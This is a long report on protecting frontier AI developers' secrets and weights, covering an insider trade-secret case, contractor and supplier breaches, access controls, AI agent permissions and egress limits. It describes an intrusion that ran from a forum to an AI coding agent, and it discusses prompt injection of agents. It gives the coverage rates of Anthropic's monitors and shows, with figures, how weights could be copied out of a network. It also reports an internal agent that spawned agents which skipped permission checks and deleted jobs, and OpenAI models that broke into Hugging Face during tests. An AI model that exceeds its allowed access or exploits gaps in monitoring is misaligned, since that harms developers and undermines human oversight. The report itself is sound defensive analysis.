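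Google therefore failed mainly in how it followed up the December alert. An investigator who finds one suspicious upload should check the employee's older transfers and outside business interests before accepting his explanation. A signed promise to delete files is useful in court but doesn't prove that the employee deleted them. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement.

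### What the courts decided

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

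Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme and his plans to work with state-controlled organisations. But he applied in December 2023, months after the uploads for which the jury convicted him. According to The Wire China, prosecutors also offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone. The case is strong evidence that an insider can steal a developer's secrets for a business in China, but much weaker evidence of Chinese state spying.

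On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000 for its losses. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives his fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the loss of his career would already deter others. Chhabria disagreed and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

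The judge had rated Ding's competence lower in August, when his ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that description is accurate, a more careful insider might go unnoticed for much longer.

Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions may discourage companies from using stolen secrets, but Mint reported that Ding's own company had already closed by the time he was sentenced.

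### What employees can take to their next job

AI researchers often move between competitors, and a developer can't treat everyone who leaves as a thief. Ding's lawyers presented him as an ordinary engineer preparing to start a company while still at Google. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that they said he had copied notes to help him remember his own work, and that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. The jury did not accept this defense, but many honest employees also keep notes.

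A company can trace a copied file much more easily than an idea an employee remembers. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding to tell its engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. He was partly right, because people may use their general skills and experience for a new employer, but US law can protect a specific trade secret even if they have memorised it.

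A developer can make the rules clearer by telling departing staff which projects remain confidential and asking them to return their notes. It can also review the file transfers of everyone who resigns, whatever their next job. Ding resigned on 26 December, three days before the tip arrived, so a routine review might have exposed him without the tip. The review should go back at least a year, because he made most of his uploads long before he resigned.

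### Insider-risk teams and recruits from intelligence agencies

An insider-risk team tries to notice suspicious behaviour before someone reports it. It compares file transfers, sign-ins, building access and travel with what managers know about a person's work. Most unusual behaviour has an innocent explanation, such as a deadline or a family emergency, so the team's main skill is deciding which cases to investigate and how thoroughly.

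Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch its own staff in "internal risk" roles, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors insider risk.

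Former intelligence officers may know how a foreign service approaches a target, for example by offering consulting work or threatening relatives. They may also be used to workplaces where employees accept far more intrusive checks than most researchers would. Hiring them shows that the companies take the threat seriously, but outsiders can't tell from this how many insiders the teams would catch.

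Members of the team can read sensitive information about their colleagues, and a spy among them could learn whom the company suspects. A developer should therefore monitor the team too, and have someone outside it review its investigations.

### Vetting by nationality

The main argument for treating citizens of certain countries differently is that their governments can threaten relatives who live within reach, and even a loyal employee may give in. Supporters can also cite Ding, a Chinese citizen who took Google's secrets to promote a company in China.

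Critics consider such vetting unfair because it judges people by their origin rather than their conduct. They can point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that began under the first Trump administration and led to mostly failed prosecutions of US academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised it, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. At Ding's trial, prosecutors took care to separate the charges from his nationality. One of them, Casey Boome, told the jury that it was not a crime to start a business in China or to want to help the country succeed.

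A nationality rule would also exclude many people whom AI developers want to hire. Suppose a developer has 300 Chinese employees and three of them would steal secrets for Beijing. Dismissing all 300 would remove those three and 297 honest people, some of whom might take their skills to Chinese competitors. The rule also wouldn't catch an American willing to sell secrets for money.

Supporters of barring a nationality from a company could answer that a single theft, especially of a dangerous model's weights, might do more harm than losing hundreds of researchers. That is a serious argument for very strict checks on the few people who can reach the weights, but it only weakly supports a company-wide ban, because most employees don't need that access.

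Nationality is also a poor way to identify applicants using false identities, because they choose which nationality to claim. The North Koreans in the Australian case, for example, said they were Chinese.

Ding's case offers limited support for screening applicants. He had lived in the United States since 2010 and, according to The Wire China, first exchanged messages with a recruiter in China in August 2020, more than a year after he joined Google. When Google hired him, his nationality might have been the only warning sign. Later signs came from his conduct, including the uploads, an undisclosed company and a colleague's use of his badge. However, a company that relies only on conduct may not notice a thief until after the secrets have been stolen.

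Checks based on a person's job and specific ties are fairer. A company could require everyone with access to model weights to disclose outside work, large debts and relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. Google similarly limits network access for any employee who visits China, North Korea or Iran. Questions about relatives abroad would still affect immigrants more, so the company should let people explain their circumstances and challenge a decision.

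Treating employees fairly also matters for security. If a foreign official visits a researcher's parents and hints that they could lose their pensions, the company needs the researcher to report the visit. He is much less likely to do so if he expects to lose his job.

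## Securing contractors, suppliers and outside testers

Many of the people who work on a frontier AI developer's models work for other firms, which grade training examples, run data centres or test new models for dangerous abilities. The developer doesn't interview these workers or own their laptops, but some of them can access things it badly wants to protect.

### What outsiders hold

Data-labelling firms recruit people to write example answers, compare a model's replies and try to provoke harmful ones. Developers use the results in the later stages of training. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Labelling firms may also hold a developer's instructions and scoring guides, which can reveal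 what the developer wants its next model to do well.

Cloud companies hold a model's weights whenever it runs on their machines. Chipmakers normally have no copy of them, but they write low-level software for the chips, and a back door in that software could expose whatever the chips process. Analytics services, which record how customers use a website or application, typically hold names, email addresses and device details that would help a spy write a convincing message to a customer.

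Outside testers examine models, sometimes before release. Anthropic has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Those who test a model's hacking ability often get a version with weaker safeguards, because the usual filters would hide what it can do. Testers can also learn where the developer's own defences are weak, so their notes would be very useful to an intruder. ai.rud.is reported that a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its models internally and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

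Developers often share suppliers. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at the three companies involved one testing firm. In Anthropic's incidents, which were not thefts, Claude models reached real computer systems because someone had left internet access open in a third-party test environment. But a state that broke into a shared testing firm might get access to several developers' unreleased models at once.

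### The contractors' key to Claude Mythos Preview

After receiving an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that a program uses to reach a model. They used the key on models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

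The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, which ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. The Next Web reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into the company's core networks.

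The 90-minute response is good evidence of how fast Anthropic can react, but not of how well it can detect misuse. Its own monitoring had apparently missed the contractors, and a spy would have been more careful than they were to avoid being reported.

The press had probably already reported the same incident. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it earlier that month. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating possible access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The timing and the involvement of a contractor both match. The group also claimed to have reached other unreleased models, which would make sense if its key gave access to several models.

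The accounts differ on how the group got in. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this person's credentials and details from a breach at another company, Mercor, to locate Mythos. Anthropic's risk report instead describes labelling contractors who exploited a flaw. Both may refer to similar work, because labellers spend much of their time evaluating a model's answers. However, neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the key with the forum, so the link between the two accounts remains an inference.

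None of these accounts suggests that a state was involved. Bloomberg's source said the group had avoided cybersecurity work, and The Decoder reported that it used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

An intelligence service with the same key could have asked the model to look for zero-days in software that its targets use. It could also have saved the model's answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) worried far more about that possibility than about the chance that the contractors had sought help with a biological weapon. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers distillation successful when someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the model trained on them improves at high-risk tasks. Collecting that many in two weeks would take a little over 700 transcripts a day, which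 a short program could do. But the state would not have obtained the model's weights, and it would have lost access when Anthropic revoked the key.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hackers reached it through LiteLLM, a free software library that lets a program send requests to many AI models.

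In March 2026 malicious code got into LiteLLM through a compromised component, much as it had with axios, and exposed passwords and keys on systems that used the library. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, though these figures come from a machine-written summary. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed it was one of the victims.

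TechCrunch examined a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which referred to Slack messages and included videos that seemed to show workers talking with Mercor's AI systems, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Contractors who sued Mercor said the breach also exposed recordings of their job interviews, biometric data from their faces and screenshots of their computers. Mercor called the lawsuits' claims speculative (PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026)).

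It is less clear how much the thieves learned about developers' training methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported in its summary that the attack had exposed training methods, but its headline, which said only that they were at risk, is closer to the published evidence. A screenshot of a worker's task could reveal which skill a developer is trying to improve and how it scores answers, but the sample TechCrunch described did not include a specific training method.

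Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened their own investigations. By July, the breach had cost Mercor its business with Meta, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Yet Mercor was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion. If investors worry this little about a breach, developers can't rely on them to make suppliers improve their security, so developers have to demand it in their contracts.

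None of these reports attributes the breach to a state, but the exposed data could be very useful to an intelligence service. One class action covers more than 40,000 people, and their files might show who has worked on which developer's models. A spy could then offer those people consulting work. Interview recordings and face images would also help a fake applicant impersonate a qualified specialist. If the press account of the forum group is right, information from Mercor had already helped outsiders find an unreleased model at one of its customers.

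### Limiting what a supplier can reach

A developer can start by listing everything each supplier can reach, including models, accounts, keys, shared folders and chat channels, and naming an employee responsible for each connection. It is easy to leave something large off this list. Anthropic admitted that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", although tens of thousands of people were using them.

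The developer can then remove whatever the supplier doesn't need. Most of the 50,000 people on Anthropic's platforms could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Someone comparing two answers to a medical question can usually work from saved text, without access to the model. People hired to provoke bad behaviour do need to talk to the model, but they seldom need access to every model the company has. A developer can also use code names for unreleased models and projects in a supplier's instructions, so that a leak reveals less.

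If a supplier does need access to a model, its key should work only for that model and task, and expire when the task ends. The contractors' key would have done much less harm if it had opened only the models in their assignment. Better still, the developer can keep the key on its own server, which passes each approved request to the model and returns the answer. The contractor's browser then never receives the key, although a flaw in the server could still expose it. Short-lived keys don't stop a contractor from sharing a screen or letting a friend use the account.

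Identity checks are harder because a labelling firm may take on thousands of people in a few weeks and pay them by the task. Outside vendors vetted the people on Anthropic's platforms, and the company found that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of person who might seek a chemical or biological weapon. It wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer, who tries to make a model misbehave. North Korean remote workers have already applied to staffing and consulting firms. If one in a thousand of those 50,000 people had used a false identity, 50 of them would have had access under false identities.

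Checking everyone in person would be slow and expensive, so a developer could require it only for people who talk to unreleased models or use models without their normal filters. Others could work from saved text after a lighter check. The Mercor lawsuits also show a risk of vetting, which is that a supplier storing passports, face scans and interview videos becomes a better target for thieves. The developer can require the supplier to delete these records after confirming each person's identity and keep only a note of the result.

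### Watching suppliers and cutting them off

The developer should keep logs on its own systems of how suppliers use its models, since an intruder who takes over a supplier may be able to alter the supplier's logs. Such logging can fail. At Anthropic, the filters against biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms for eleven months, during which people exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught.

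Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the transcripts. It used a Claude model to search them, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. Employees read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about this gap, but it depends heavily on the model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of the same kind were now more likely.

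Logs are more useful when someone compares many requests over time. A single question about a software flaw may look harmless, but a labeller who asks hundreds at night is doing something outside the job. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks involving stolen customer accounts or keys, and only by comparing requests this way. Anthropic can also set an alarm for when someone uses a supplier's key to try to open a model outside the supplier's task, without having to judge what the person is asking.

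In August 2026, Anthropic introduced rules for outside organisations that run hacking tests on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys must stay outside that environment. Before every evaluation, testers must check this configuration and have the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision. During the test, a monitor must alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

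Anthropic wrote these rules to contain its models, but some also make theft harder. An intruder who takes over the test environment finds no key there and has few ways to send data out. The published rules don't cover checks on the testers' staff or how testers should protect their notes and results. A developer could add rules on both without limiting what testers may publish. Using fewer testers would also reduce the risk of theft, but fewer independent people would then be looking for dangerous abilities.

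The developer has to know how to disconnect a supplier that reports a break-in, at any hour and without waiting for the supplier's help. It can rehearse on an agreed day by revoking one supplier's keys, accounts and access to shared folders and chat channels, then checking from the outside whether anything still works. The rehearsal also shows which of the developer's own projects stop without that supplier. If training depends on one labelling firm, managers will hesitate to cut that firm off, so the developer needs either a second firm or enough saved data to continue for a few weeks. The contract should require the supplier to report a suspected breach within hours and to keep the evidence.

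### Cloud partners

A developer can give a labelling firm saved text instead of a model, but running a model in a cloud company's data centre requires putting the weights there. The developer can encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module that the cloud company's staff do not control. The machine still has to decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and without confidential computing, someone who controls that machine may be able to read them.

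The developer therefore has to know who at the cloud company can control those machines. It can ask the company to reserve separate machines for it, screen their administrators, require approval before each login and send the developer a record of each session. An engineer who replaces a failed disk may also leave the building with part of a model on it, so the company can destroy disks on site or make sure they hold only encrypted data.

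An intruder could carry out many cloud thefts without a corrupt administrator, for example by using the developer's own stolen credentials to have the service copy a storage folder to an outside account. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says it guards against this by restricting where cloud storage may be located, requiring people with powerful cloud accounts to prove their identity again every hour, and rejecting sensitive operations from unapproved networks. The network restriction makes a stolen credential useless for those operations unless the thief can also work from an approved network. Anthropic lists ten controls for protecting model weights but has redacted caveats about six of them without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have gaps.

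Anthropic buys computing power from providers whose security varies, so the safety of its weights depends on more than its best-protected data centre. Such a developer could put its most capable models only with the providers that meet its strictest requirements and use the others for older models or for cleaning data. This becomes expensive when chips are scarce, because the provider with spare machines may be the one with weaker security.

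Cutting off a cloud partner is also much harder than cutting off a labelling firm. Customers lose service unless another provider can take over, but a standby provider needs its own copy of the weights, which gives attackers another place to steal them from. One compromise is to leave an encrypted copy with the backup provider and release the key only in an emergency. The developer can rehearse this with an older model by moving customers across and then revoking the first provider's keys. However, revoking the keys does not protect weights that someone copied from memory while the model was running.

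## Limiting who can reach weights and code

A developer has far more control over its own staff's accounts than over a cloud company's data centre. It can decide which people and programs may open the weights and source code, and each account that loses access is one fewer that an intruder could steal to reach them.

### How access control works

A system controls access by establishing who is asking (authentication), deciding whether that person may do what they ask (authorisation) and recording the result (logging).

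People usually sign in with a password and something they carry, such as a phone. Repeating this for every file they open would be impractical, so other services accept an access token from the first sign-in instead. Large companies generally use one sign-in system, known as single sign-on, for many services. This lets the company shut all of a departing employee's accounts at once, but an intruder who controls the system can pose as anyone in the company.

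Permissions normally come with membership of a group, such as everyone who works on training. An engineer who changes teams joins a new group but often stays in the old one, so permissions accumulate unless someone removes them. Security teams try to follow the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the permissions needed for the work at hand. An AI developer can also replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access on request. For example, an engineer who has to repair a damaged file requests two hours of access, gives a reason and loses the permission when the time is up.

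Programs need accounts too, for example to load weights onto a server. These accounts are easy to forget because no employee's departure prompts someone to remove them. When Anthropic reduced standing access in 2026, it included automated accounts. It also made its internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, so an intruder on one machine can't simply pose as a service allowed to fetch the weights.

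A log records which account opened what, when and from where. It can show afterwards what a thief reached, as Google's logs did with Ding, though it doesn't stop the theft. An intruder with an administrator's rights may try to delete the entries, so the company should copy each entry immediately to a separate system that its ordinary administrators can't change.

### What Anthropic's controls stop

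Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists ten controls that protect model weights. Three limit how fast data can leave, restrict where cloud storage can be located, and collect logs in one place. The other seven govern access, and each makes a particular kind of attack harder.

Staff sign in with a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret number. A thief can build a fake sign-in page and pass whatever the victim types there to the real one, including a code from a phone. The hardware key prevents this because its response is tied to the web address the browser is visiting, so a response given to the fake page doesn't work on the real one. The key doesn't help once a thief has copied a token from a computer where the employee has already signed in.

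Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can sign in to systems containing weights, so a thief can't use a stolen password from their own laptop. This check doesn't stop malware on an approved laptop, or someone hired under a false identity who controls one through a laptop farm.

Employees' devices run only programs that the company has approved in advance, which blocks unknown malware whether it arrives by email or download. This restriction is weaker against the NodeJS and Python scripts that North Korean groups send to programmers, because a software company can hardly ban the programs that run those scripts.

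Because powerful cloud accounts require an identity check every hour, a thief who copies a session can use it for at most an hour, unless he still has access to the owner's computer when the owner signs in again. An hour may be long enough to create a new account, so someone has to watch for new accounts.

Sensitive systems accept requests only from approved networks, so the thief also has to work through a machine inside one, where the company is more likely to notice him. Network segmentation limits what he can reach from that machine. Anthropic separates systems by sensitivity, so breaking into a less sensitive one doesn't lead directly to the weights. Engineers can accidentally remove these barriers when they change the infrastructure, so Anthropic runs automatic tests where it can to check that the machines are still isolated from each other as intended.

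Two-party approval requires a second employee to approve each request for access to the weights. It guards against misuse of an account that has passed every other check, either because it belongs to an insider or because a thief controls an authorized laptop. It works only if the second employee considers each request, and someone who approves thirty a day and has never seen a bad one will probably approve the next without scrutiny. Anthropic withheld part of its description of this control for public safety reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it has exceptions, for example in an emergency.

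Anthropic does not claim that these controls stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines by access rather than skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A salesman without such access who takes a competitor's bribe is therefore an unsophisticated insider, whom the protections should stop. If he moves to a team whose members may request access to the weights, he becomes a sophisticated insider, even if his skills have not changed.

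OpenAI has described its approach in more general terms. *The Defender's Window*, by its president, Greg Brockman, names least privilege, network isolation and systems in which a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. OpenAI also uses its models to look for accounts with too many permissions and for places where one system trusts another by mistake. Brockman does not list the controls on the weights, so outsiders can't compare them with Anthropic's one by one. Ding's indictment gives some detail about Google's controls, but only as they were at the time of his thefts.

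### How much a shorter list helps

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each account with standing access to the weights has an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year. With 200 such accounts, the chance that none is compromised is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 63%. With 20 accounts, it falls to about 10%.

Attackers might respond by concentrating on the remaining 20 people. They would have to raise the risk for each account from 0.5% to about 4.9% to cancel the benefit of cutting access from 200 people to 20.

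Two-party approval reduces the risk much further. If an intruder needs two of the 20 accounts, the company is safe in any year when none or only one is compromised. The chance that two or more are compromised in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰ − 20 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹, or about 0.45%.

That figure depends heavily on accounts being compromised independently, but real accounts have a lot in common. Suppose all 20 people sign in through one system, and an intruder has a 1% chance each year of taking it over. The intruder could then pose as both requester and approver, which raises the total chance to about 1.4%, three times as high. Careless approval can raise the risk even more. If an intruder who holds one account can get a false request approved one time in four, the chance is about 2.7%, even with a perfectly secure sign-in system.

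A developer can make the two people's accounts more independent by having the approver confirm with a hardware key on a different computer, through a system separate from the ordinary sign-in.

### How outside researchers reached OpenAI's code

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used a flaw in OpenAI's shared sign-in to get from its public discussion forum to its private code. They were looking for flaws to report. The company that makes the forum's software, Discourse, also hosts the forum.

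Discourse passes some uploaded pictures to a free image library. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) write that they began examining this step on 23 July with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which found that the installed version of the library lacked some security fixes. The library's programmers had changed the faulty code the year before but hadn't labelled the change as a security fix, which may be why Discourse's version never received it.

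Opus 4.8 struggled to turn the flaw into a working attack. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which built one in a few hours, according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. The researchers gained control of the forum's server early on 25 July.

There they found access tokens belonging to people who had signed in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. The tokens should have worked only on the forum, but Mint reported that they also worked on ChatGPT and that some belonged to OpenAI employees. Anyone with an employee's token could use that employee's ChatGPT account without a password or a hardware key. This second flaw was OpenAI's own, and the company has not publicly described it, according to The Hacker News. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly why the tokens worked on ChatGPT.

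One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code on GitHub. The researchers told that employee's Codex to suggest a harmless change to a documentation file that added their team's name as proof of access. They had started looking at the forum less than 72 hours earlier.

The repository where rootxharsh and colleagues could have read files reportedly holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but not its weights. They say they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata, which describes the repository rather than containing its code. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the suggested change. Employees can also connect ChatGPT to Slack and email, but rootxharsh and colleagues say only that they could theoretically have had that access. Both they and OpenAI have a reason to understate what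 was read, and OpenAI owns the logs that could show how much was.

The researchers first reported the flaw to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC that day. It was still open hours later, when they used the employee's account between 13:30 and 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, about 14 hours after the first report. It had limited what the forum's sign-in tokens could do and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Discourse repaired its software and isolated its image processing, though Mint dates the repair to 25 July and the researchers date it to 27 July.

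Fourteen hours was a quick response for a Saturday, but it shows only how OpenAI acts when someone reports a flaw. A spy would have kept the tokens and continued reading instead of reporting it. Other companies might not have noticed either. According to TechRadar, when the researchers tried the image flaw elsewhere, they sent thousands of pictures and repeatedly crashed the systems that processed them, but they know of only one company, Shopify, that detected this.

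That wider research took three people two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI fees. Excluding salaries, this is within the budget RAND gives to OC2, its second-lowest class of attacker. The researchers had a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers only to qualified security specialists. However, according to Mint, the security firm ThreatDown found criminals selling access to accounts of this kind for as little as $800. A North Korean group could therefore afford the same tools.

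Hardware keys would not have stopped this attack, because the tokens came from people who had already signed in. Restricting employees' ChatGPT accounts to company devices probably would have. A similar restriction on GitHub might have failed, because the requests came from Codex, which had permission to access it. Code review kept the researchers' change out of OpenAI's software, but it does not stop an intruder from reading the code.

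OpenAI paid $6,500 for the finding about its own sign-in system and stressed that its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded the forum. OpenAI can't reasonably invite people to attack another company's servers, but state hackers ignore such exclusions. A developer therefore has to test for itself how far an intruder could get from each outside service that accepts its sign-in.

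Brockman later said OpenAI had put a quarter of its production engineers on defensive work and found and fixed "a number of serious issues", Mint reported. He did not say whether any of the issues involved sign-in tokens.

### Why code is harder to lock down than weights

Few people need to read a model's weights, but engineers read source code all day. They search it for examples, copy it to their laptops and change it. The systems that test and build the software also need copies.

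Hacktron's suggested change was number 1,186,742 in OpenAI's main repository. GitHub normally numbers such items in order, so OpenAI's staff and programs had probably opened more than a million. Someone can review each change before it takes effect, as many software companies require, but work would stop if a second person had to approve every reading of a file.

Code is also small, so limiting how fast data can leave the network does little to protect a training method that fits in a few files.

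A developer can put the files that describe how it trains its next model in a separate repository that only the training team can open, and leave its website code open to all engineers. Narrower permissions reduce what a thief can take. The TanStack malware, for example, could reach only the repositories that its two victims at OpenAI could open. However, engineers find faults more slowly when they can't see how everything fits together. The company can also set an alarm for any account that reads far more than its owner's work requires.

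### AI agents with an employee's permissions

The easiest way to set up an AI agent is to let it use the account of the employee who started it, with access to everything that account can reach. *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, a Chinese report by 李 on the Hacktron case, warns that an intruder who takes over such an account may inherit the permissions of every service connected to it. It recommends protecting agents' credentials almost as strictly as administrators' credentials.

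Thieves can also try to steal the agent's own token. SiliconANGLE reported in March 2026 that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust had found a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that let them run commands in the temporary environment where it works. From there they could copy the short-lived token that Codex used to fetch code from GitHub. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to The Hacker News.

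An intruder who can mislead an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it will read, may not need to steal anything. The agent then acts for the intruder with its owner's permissions, and the log records its actions as those of an authorised user.

Developers can't simply take away AI agents' access to code. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), so agents there must be able to read and change much of it.

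Asking a person to approve an agent's actions works poorly in practice. At Anthropic, Claude Code usually shows users any command that isn't on their list of permitted commands. In its February report, Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant to the task, probably because users hardly ever see one. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

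Anthropic has a second model check what its agents do. In February, the check covered at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. In a test on 187 artificial cases with subtle attacks, the model caught 91%. Even if it did as well on real attacks, it might have had only about a 9% chance of flagging a session that ended straight after one harmful command, because it may have checked only 10% of commands. The check produced about 10,000 alarms a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

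By August, Anthropic was checking 25% of the more consequential actions by its common coding agents, and its researchers were reviewing about 50 cases a week, according to ai.rud.is. These checks happen after the agents act, so they can reveal a theft but not prevent it. Anthropic designed them to catch a misbehaving model, but an agent hijacked by an intruder might well leave similar traces.

ai.rud.is also describes an incident that the checks missed. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log or monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.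 It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. No intruder was involved, but one who had taken over that employee's account could have started agents with the same freedom.

An AI agent may also probe a company's access controls without instructions from an outsider. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models first exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained access to the internet.

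Some internal AI tools may have access to more information than almost any employee. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites one unnamed source who says OpenAI's security team uses a version with access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. If so, a thief would gain more from that tool's account than from most engineers' accounts.

A developer can reduce these risks by giving each agent its own account instead of letting it use its user's. The developer can limit that account to the repository needed for the task, close it when the task ends, and tell from its logs whether the person or the agent opened a file. Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents in isolated environments or with an automatic check on their actions. For anything involving weights, a company can require a person to touch a hardware key, which an agent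 can't do.

Agents with access add to the number of accounts a company has to protect. If it cuts the number of people with access from 200 to 20, but gives each of the 20 ten agents with standing access, it has 220 accounts to protect.

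## Making weights hard to carry away

A developer that has cut the number of accounts with access to its weights should still plan for an intruder taking over one of those accounts. The intruder then has to copy a very large file out of the network, and the file's size helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes up a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte.

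### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a computing cluster in a given time. Dividing a terabyte (8 trillion bits) by the permitted speed gives the time a thief needs to move a terabyte out. The thief may accept a slightly worse model to get a much smaller file, so the table includes tenfold compression.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full trillion-parameter model | Compressed tenfold |
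|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 3 months |

The bandwidth limit only delays a theft, so someone still has to notice it and stop it. If the security team takes 30 days to do that, a thief copying at 10 megabits a second will have finished three weeks earlier. At 100 kilobits a second, he will have about 3% of the file, or about a third if he compressed it first. Part of a model is of little use, but he can keep it and come back for the rest.

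The limit also has to cover the whole cluster. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and copies a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the company limited each server to 100 kilobits a second but set no overall limit, the servers could together send a gigabit a second, and the attacker would have the whole model in 2.2 hours.

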